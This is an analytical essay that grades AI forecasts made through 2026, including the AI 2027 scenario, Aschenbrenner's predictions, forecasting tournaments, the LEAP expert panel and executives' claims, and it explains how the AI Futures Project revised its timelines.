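The scenario's most important forecast is how much AI speeds up AI research, because everything after March 2027 depends on it. That forecast also received one of the worst grades, since the team estimated that the speed-up had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace.

*AI 2027* was written before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, and the AI Futures Project explained to a reader that its estimate of AI's effect on research speed in early 2025 had therefore been too high. This is a partial defence, because the team measures AI's gain from that original estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the team had thought AI was already making research 1.2 times as fast and would reach 1.4, when the true figures were 1.0 and then 1.2. AI would have gained as much as predicted, yet the score would be zero. Misjudging the present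 is still a real error in a forecast that builds on it.

METR's November report on Anthropic changed this grade substantially. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7x overall speed-up from METR's estimates. By the scenario's rule of thumb, that corresponds to algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast, which would put reality ahead of the scenario. If the overall speed-up is instead 1.3x, which METR also considers plausible, the figure is about 1.5x and reality is still behind. The November estimate also contradicted what the team had forecast in August, when it considered so large a speed-up very unlikely.

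The time horizon moved in the opposite direction. In February, the 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the graph the team originally showed readers contained an error, and the horizon was growing only 0.66 times as fast as on that graph. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for the published forecast, because readers could judge only the graph they saw.

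The year-end target is much harder to hit. In the typical run, the 80% horizon reaches about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that METR's figure passed three hours in April and seems on track for Todd's forecast of about six hours by the end of the year. Six hours would be a twentieth of the 120 hours, a gap of 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at one doubling every four months.

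The prediction was on pace in February but far behind by December because its curve gets steeper over time. Getting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February to 120 hours by December would have taken a doubling about every six weeks. Such a curve is easy to match in its early years and much harder to match later, so the good grade in February was weak evidence that the rest of the curve was right. Companies' unreleased models may be somewhat better than the ones METR has measured, but probably not 20 times better.

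### Did progress catch up with the scenario in 2026?

By the summer of 2026 the team had raised its central estimate to about 75% of the scenario's pace. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions count and how one averages them.

Part of the rise comes from the team no longer grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. If five categories averaged 0.65x and the benchmark category scored 0.19x, dropping that category would raise the average to 0.77x, even if nothing else had changed. The real categories and scores differ, but the new figure still isn't directly comparable with the old one. Dropping old predictions makes sense when measuring how fast AI is moving now, but a measure of how accurate the authors have been should include them.

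Real progress probably also explains some of the rise, because revenue grew very fast. In the scenario, the leading company's revenue is $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd estimates Anthropic's at around $65 billion a year that month, 1.7 times as much.

The team's assessment of its own scenario for 2026 is mixed. It considers the part about automated coding early in the year very accurate. But it has seen no sign that China merged its AI projects or put enormous effort into getting more computing power, as the scenario predicted for the middle of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic also hadn't reached the level of security that the scenario gives its leading company. The largest numerical error was the prediction that more people would name AI as an important issue in one survey, which showed no change.

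### Who else has checked?

The forecasters assigned all these grades themselves. They chose the categories, decided what to drop, and judged statements too vague to score exactly. A reader of the February review pointed out, for example, that the team put the leading company's advantage at 0 to 2 months without naming the company. Some correct predictions were also easy. The team admits that its description of how companies train models was already true when *AI 2027* came out.

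The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check, and they marked themselves down heavily where they could have made excuses. The self-grading is more a reason to look for outside checks than to dismiss the result.

Independent checks are rarer than the press coverage suggests. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the uneven success of agents. OpenAI's shopping feature had done poorly in a trial with Walmart, while coding agents had improved enormously. But the article's figure for overall progress, two-thirds, is rounded from the *AI 2027* team's own figure. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period and also relies on the team's figure of 70% to 90%, though he separately checks the forecast against revenue.

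The most critical outside review is the forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*. A commenter replied that OSWorld, a test of how well AI operates a computer, probably has serious grading problems, which would make the lag hard to measure. The *AI 2027* team answered that its members' median dates were already later than 2027. That is accurate, but it doesn't change whether agents were behind the published schedule.

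### How "Situational Awareness" has held up

Several people have published scorecards for Aschenbrenner's essays. Claude did most of the analysis for one in March 2026 and much of the research and drafting for a later one. An AI can easily misread a prediction or pick an outdated figure, so the verdicts in those two are only a starting point.

According to the March scorecard, revenue was Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had extended OpenAI's early growth and concluded that a single big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. The scorecard's highest figure was $60 billion, and the later scorecard put OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion. Both assessments were soon out of date. According to Todd, citing Epoch AI data, the two companies together had passed $100 billion by July.

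That still isn't one company, so Aschenbrenner missed his target, but by much less than the scorecards suggest. Anthropic's $65 billion in September was about two-thirds of the $100 billion he forecast. If its revenue kept growing between six and ten times a year, Anthropic would reach that target in another two or three months. His forecast, which had looked like a large failure in the spring, would then have been roughly half a year too early.

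Aschenbrenner predicted that the computing power used to train the best models and the efficiency of their algorithms would each grow about threefold a year, or tenfold together. An audit in June 2025 found this roughly right, with individual models up to about three times above or below the trend. The AI Futures Project later estimated that, by February 2026, no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier. If so, the largest run stayed about the same size in a year when Aschenbrenner had predicted it would triple. The team stressed that it was very unsure, because companies keep these figures secret. Total investment in AI has grown faster than Aschenbrenner projected.

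Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The later scorecard rates this as on track, partly because GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare an AI's work with that of human experts. But GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions. When Hong gave newer models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none met the standard for an employee. Aschenbrenner was right if "outpace" means producing better answers to well-defined assignments, but was not yet right by late 2026 if it means being able to do a graduate's whole job.

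He wrongly expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fall far behind as companies guarded their secrets. The later scorecard puts the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the leaders. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a similar gap of about four months for Chinese AI on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but adds that the true gap may be larger because no Chinese model seemed to match Claude Mythos Preview. A narrower version of his claim still holds, since the best models are proprietary. This error weakens his argument more than the revenue error does, because he recommended strict secrecy to preserve a long American lead.

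His two boldest near-term predictions are still unresolved. He predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and that the US government would have a formal project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028.

### Lifland's tournament record

According to the biographies Kokotajlo and Lifland published with the scenario, Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. The platform asks forecasters for probabilities on questions with fixed deadlines and definite answers, so this record, unlike the others, doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a story.

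Such forecasts are usually judged by their Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The platform compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question, so choosing easy questions isn't enough to climb the ranking. But an all-time ranking favours people who have answered many questions over several years.

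Most of the questions are about international politics, security and technology policy, such as whether a government will tighten its export rules by a certain date or how much money will flow into an industry next year. Most have answers within months or a year or two. Lifland also belonged to Samotsvety, a small team that won competitions on the same platform when it had a different name.

His record is good evidence that he handles probabilities carefully and updates sensibly on news. It includes no questions like "when will AI replace a company's researchers?", because none of those have answers yet. The record is also his alone, and his median date for the superhuman coder was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, so his tournament results don't directly support the scenario's date of March 2027.

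### Have any robot-factory predictions come due?

No forecast of robot factories had come due by early December 2026. The earliest date for them in *AI 2027* is February 2028, when OpenBrain starts buying car plants in the slowdown ending. Aschenbrenner gave no year for his robot factories. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay did not include any, and he told Collier that he had never claimed humanoid robots would be everywhere.

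Kokotajlo's prediction about chip factories is the nearest thing to a test, and it was wrong. He wrote that the chip shortage would start to ease in 2024 because the industry would have had time to build "lots of new fabs". *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* counts seven new plants between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Companies had planned many more plants, but nearly all of those were late, and the shortage got worse.

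Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that people with early dates for AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He used to think so too but now considers it a myth. He pointed out that he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots, and that he had correctly predicted no visible effect on economic growth by 2026. Collier replied that she was asking about physical things, not how widely people use AI. She was right to separate the two, because a company can add a million chatbot users without building a factory, though it will eventually need more chips.

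One wrong prediction about chip plants is very little evidence, and the data centre forecast in *AI 2027* is a partial counterexample, since computing power has grown about as fast as predicted. But chip plants are more like robot factories than data centres are, because chip plants and robot factories both depend on specialized machines that few companies can make.

Even in 2028, the robot predictions will be hard to grade separately from the software ones. The authors expect car plants to convert quickly because superintelligent AI will manage the work. If neither superintelligence nor the robots have appeared by then, the scenario's dates will have been wrong, but its claim about how fast factories could be built under superintelligent management will still be untested.

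## How accurate have other forecasters of AI been?

The closest comparison for Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions is a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions. The institute has since started a regular panel of experts, and hundreds of other people made numerical forecasts of what AI would do in 2025. Most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while several company heads expected too much.

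### The 2022 tournament

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, and the others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

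Four of the answered questions tested expectations about what AI could do. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts. The fourth question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on what actually happened:

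| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but the results surprised both groups. Their errors were closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones. All four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, so anyone who didn't expect that improvement was likely to get every question wrong.

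Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Both climate forecasts depended on companies building expensive plants, as forecasts of robot factories do, but two technologies are too few to establish a rule.

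Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. This modestly supports the trend-based methods behind the 2027 dates, at least for forecasts two or three years ahead.

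Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also looks better next to the tournament's forecasts, although he tended to underestimate AI too. A year after he published it, some of the world's best forecasters gave the olympiad result only about a one-in-40 chance.

### Experts on the current panel

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers make new forecasts every month. The institute says about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies have warned about.

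Few of the panel's questions have answers yet. One early result concerns the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately.

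The miss is smaller in absolute terms, because the set had only 15 hard problems. The experts' forecast amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one AI from three to five. Forecasters also disagreed a lot around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

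The panel was also too cautious about METR's time horizons. In April and May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

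If the horizon ends the year at about six hours, as Todd expects, it will have doubled twice in eight months, while the experts expected about 1.2 doublings. Their forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.8, and the typical run of the *AI 2027* model would be too high by a factor of 20. The experts would be much closer, though they had a much easier task, since they were forecasting eight months ahead and the *AI 2027* team 20 months.

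In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. That may have happened 14 years early. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published his proof with Claude of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks a week later and that the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has not yet recognised it.

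If the proof stands, the experts correctly rated it more likely than not, at 60%, but they probably didn't expect it so soon. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would mean only about a 7% chance by November 2026.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI's progress over the next year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most participants had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their views were therefore much closer to those in *AI 2027* than to the public's.

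The last column of this table shows the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, the same measure used in the AI Futures Project's grades. A value above 1x means the forecasters predicted too small a gain.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06x |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78x |
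| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74x |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35x |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02x |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3x |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11x |

On average across the five benchmarks, AI gained about 20% more than the median forecaster expected. Many respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Those whose SWE-bench forecasts were too high also had sensible reasons, such as how hard companies were working to improve that score.

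The starting figures aren't perfect, because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering. The model scored about 72% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath. The pace on SWE-bench falls to 0.56x if it is measured from o3's score.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure that was too low. Revenue at the end of 2024 was really about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's 3.4-fold growth to that figure gives $22 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, so people who were unusually excited about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it. *AI 2027* came closer on revenue, but it could draw on several more months of data.

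Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasters by. OpenAI also decides its own ratings, so forecasters had to predict how the company would behave as well as how capable its models would be.

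People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 also predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. These predictions don't have to go together, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of AI's ability to replace workers. The group with later dates was very slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year of benchmark results didn't favour either side on when such machines will arrive.

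### The forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest launched a second survey in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, labour uplift and public opinion. It has no results yet because the forecasts run to the end of December.

Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has published her own forecasts for 2026. Her 2025 forecasts were slightly too optimistic about most benchmarks and far too low on revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. Her median forecast for the three companies' combined revenue rate in December 2026 was $110 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July, so she will probably be too low again.

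She also listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones at about 20%. In August she checked them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and had solved every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, both from the easier list. It was far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. Writing a publishable mathematics paper, from the harder list, was a borderline case because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions but still explained its work badly.

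Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that the milestones had to be tasks that are easy to describe precisely, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

For more extreme events in 2026, she gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research, a 5% chance of an AI better than top experts in every domain, and a 2.5% chance of AI systems that could survive and multiply without people. If none of these has happened by the end of 2026, she will have forecast well, but a more sceptical forecaster who gave each a 1% chance will have done slightly better.

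### Why a moving median proves nothing yet

The research group AI Impacts has asked large numbers of AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date jumped to 2047. None of those years has come, so all three forecasts are still open. The jump shows that researchers changed their minds, and they could return to a later date next year. Journalists often treat such a jump as evidence that AI is arriving sooner, or that the earlier researchers were wrong.

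The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than a year of news. In the same 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116, almost 70 years after their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet the two dates should be about the same, since such machines should make it possible to automate every occupation. Quoting only one date can make the researchers look either excited or sceptical.

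Some of the narrower predictions can be judged. The 2016 researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do this reasonably well by 2023. They expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, and that prediction is still open. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would do everything better than people by 2027. If that doesn't happen, it won't show they were wrong, because something with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

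On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, the median date for the first general AI moved from around the middle of the century to the early 2030s within a few years. That forecast can't be scored either, but forecasts on the site's short-term questions can, and they have had errors in both directions. In early 2025, the median forecast for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%. The result was 40.7%, below what even the most cautious quarter of forecasters expected.

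Around the same time, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. AI models won gold in July but weren't yet publicly available, so November may have been very close. Only 15 people had answered each question.

### Executives and sceptics by one standard

Predictions are scored here by the speaker's own deadline and the ordinary meaning of the words, and left unscored if the deadline hasn't passed. This is fairer than what people tend to do, which is to judge executives by their boldest remarks and sceptics by their most careful ones. The quotations below come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, one of a yearly series in which she collects and grades such claims.

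| Who | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human at anything, "for sure" | End of 2026 | Open, very likely wrong |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | World-class AI mathematicians "likely" within a year | Spring 2026 | Right or slightly late |
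| OpenAI | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Too cautious, if the Riemann proof stands |
| Gary Marcus | No AI does more than four tasks on a list of difficult ones | End of 2025 | Right |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | AGI in about a decade | About 2035 | Open |

Amodei later said that AI was writing 90% of the code inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. But he hadn't limited his prediction to those companies, and most people who heard it would have thought he meant programming in general. Taylor adds that lines of code are a poor measure, because a programmer's most important decisions may take up very few lines.

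Marcus's list comes from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage that runs until the end of 2027. The tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus was right about 2025, but it was fairly safe to predict that AI wouldn't manage several very hard tasks within a year. His best-known claim, from the 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", had no deadline or measure of success, so nobody can score it. He also predicted that household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, which fits the small number of humanoids doing useful work.

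Karpathy's estimate of a decade is often cited against the 2027 dates, but it's a rough guess, as he said himself. It won't count for or against his record as a forecaster until about 2035.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on which predictions are counted. By September 2026, the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger had counted one success among five settled predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate executives usually are. One of the four failures it lists is a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. That claim is too weak to count as either a failure or a success.

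### Which way was each group wrong?

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as six to 18 months. He says he underestimated progress too, although critics had accused his March 2025 article of repeating the industry's hype.

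Errors about tests and errors about the wider world often go in different directions:

| Group | Benchmarks and well-defined tasks | Effects in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too slow | Few answers yet |
| Experts in the institute's studies | Too slow | Few answers yet |
| AI Digest respondents | About right, slightly slow | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Company heads | Mixed | Too fast on coding and jobs |
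| Authors of *AI 2027* | Somewhat too fast | Revenue about right, politics less accurate |
| Sceptics | Rarely gave numbers | Right so far about household robots |

Forecasters of AI's real-world effects can underestimate sales while overestimating automation. Revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected, but Naam found that AI was far less reliable on real research tasks than forecasters had inferred from benchmarks. Companies evidently pay for AI that still needs a lot of supervision.

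The period also favours people who expected fast progress. Someone who always predicts rapid improvement looks accurate after 18 months of it, but would miss a slowdown. None of these groups has yet had to forecast AI through a long period of slow progress.

### A sceptic's predictions for the end of 2027

Lunt (2025), a programmer, wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* to put his disagreement with *AI 2027* on record, so that he couldn't later claim credit for predictions he hadn't made. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not be meaningfully improving itself, outperforming most AI researchers or coders, or substantially speeding up software projects. He expects no useful humanoid robots and no important scientific breakthroughs from AI "except by accident". He also thinks people will broadly agree that language models have reached a plateau. He does expect some progress, including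 AI that can beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before.

Lunt's main reason is a distinction between shallow thinking, such as recalling facts or working through steps, and deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. He argues that language models are good only at shallow thinking, partly because of how they work. GPT-3 passes each piece of text through 96 layers of calculation, produces the next word or part of a word, and starts again. He compares this to a person who must write one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything else.

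The comparison goes too far. A standard language model can look back at much of what it calculated for earlier words, so it doesn't lose all of its working memory. But it can send the results of its last layers back to its first layers only through the words it writes. This restriction may matter less than Lunt thinks, because a model can write out thousands of steps before answering.

Lunt also objects that the *AI 2027* team's calculations are based on guesses. For example, to estimate the time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, the team listed four possibilities and gave each a probability and a length in years, with little evidence for the numbers. Lunt admits that his own predictions are guesses too. He gives no probabilities, so no one can measure his calibration.

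With about a year left, some of Lunt's predictions look doubtful. The Riemann proof, if mathematicians accept it, is an important breakthrough, and a proof that long isn't found by accident. Lunt could still reply that a mathematician was directing the work. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with his prediction of no meaningful self-improvement. His prediction about robots looks more accurate so far.

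Most of Lunt's claims are that something won't happen by a given date. A single event can prove such a claim wrong at any time, but the claim can't be confirmed until the date passes. The first firm test is in July 2027. By then, *AI 2027* has AI producing games of 2025 quality in a month, which Lunt says won't happen.

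## What does it mean when forecasters change their dates?

Lunt's deadline is fixed at the end of 2027, but the AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months. Since April 2025 it has moved them first later and then earlier. Newspapers reported the later dates as a postponement, and some critics took them as proof that the forecast had failed. In November 2026 the project again forecast a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027.

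The revisions are easy to misread because they mix different authors, milestones and kinds of date. This table keeps them apart:

| When | Milestone | Kind of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | Most likely year | 2027 (whole team) | 2027 (whole team) |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median | Not given | 2030 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | Median | 2028 | 2031 |
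| January 2026 | AC | Median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | Median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | Median | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | AC | Median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Median | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Median | 2027 | 2027 |
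| November 2026 | TED-AI | Chance before 2028 | 35–65% (whole team) | 35–65% (whole team) |

The TED-AI dates for April 2026 are approximate, because the team said only that they had moved about a year and a half earlier.

### Why the dates moved

In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland traces his and Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI back several years. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018, a date Lifland inferred from a single probability (30% by 2040), to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, partly because he, like most forecasters, had badly underestimated AI's progress on the MATH and MMLU tests.

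Kokotajlo and Lifland then both moved their forecasts later. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo changed his from 2027 to 2028. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him that much work would remain after AI mastered the benchmarks. He moved to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and by November he was saying "around 2030" because events were running somewhat behind the scenario. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later after correcting errors in the team's model and learning that AI had slowed developers down in METR's trial. Early results from the replacement model moved his median to 2035.

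In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. They also cited sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automation even sooner. The changes in August were smaller and came largely from the new methods based on coding uplift and revenue. Lifland kept his date later than the model's. He had done the same in 2025, choosing 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model's output was December 2028, and he thought his caution had proved right.

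METR's findings at Anthropic were the biggest single reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn those findings and other recent data into a date for the SAR:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Assume AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
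| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but all five methods rely largely on evidence from one company. If METR has misread Anthropic's data, or if Anthropic is unusual, most of these dates will be wrong in the same direction.

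### How much of the postponement was real?

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained about articles in The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and other publications. The articles compared 2027, the year the team had previously considered most likely, with dates from its new model, which were closer to medians. The model's website also showed dates based on Lifland's settings by default, and several journalists presented them as Kokotajlo's.

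*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article by a Japanese technology editor, 一色, makes the same comparison. It sets 2027 against the website's default dates, May 2031 for the AC and July 2034 for superintelligence, and concludes that the forecast slipped by about four years. But Lifland's median for automated coding moved only from 2030 to early 2032, or about a year and a half. The real change was slightly larger, because the AC is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. Well over half of the apparent four-year delay therefore came from starting with the wrong kind of date.

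The model's date for full coding automation moved by about four years. The authors' views moved less because Lifland hadn't fully trusted the old model.

The correct information was sometimes in the same article. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian report that draws on The Independent, quotes Kokotajlo saying that his team's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team says it wrote to every publication and that only one replied, denying it had made a mistake.

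The authors share the blame for the confusion. They put the year in the scenario's title and admit that they didn't display their old medians or new most likely year very prominently.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus concluded from Kokotajlo's later date that AGI isn't coming in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term. He added that even Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. The claim about Kokotajlo is just about right if the decade ends with 2029, because a median around 2030 means slightly less than even odds by then. But that median doesn't support the other two claims, because someone who holds it can still think there is a substantial chance of AGI by the end of 2028.

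Marcus had a better point about politics. He argued that the US government had built its AI policy around the idea that AGI was imminent, and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry about the new dates. Any official who planned for 2027 because of the title misunderstood the forecast, but its authors could have made that mistake much less likely.

### Reactions to the November reversal

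Kokotajlo wrote in November that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Lifland was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said, speaking for himself, that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that such short timelines are unusual even among people who worry about human extinction, a small community whose members often know one another.

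Zvi thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows AI down. Eleven days after the project's update, Naam cited OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work to argue that forecasters should be moving their dates the other way.

Zvi also criticised the forecasters for changing their minds so late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster progress for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. If he is right, the November change corrected an earlier mistake, even if the new dates are good.

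### When is changing a forecast a mistake?

A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next month should raise it today. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027, and METR is about to publish a report. If she thinks the report is equally likely to raise her estimate to 60% or lower it to 20%, her 40% makes sense, because it is the average of the two. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the report will raise it to 60% and a 10% chance that it will lower it to 20%, the weighted average is 56%, and that should be her estimate now.

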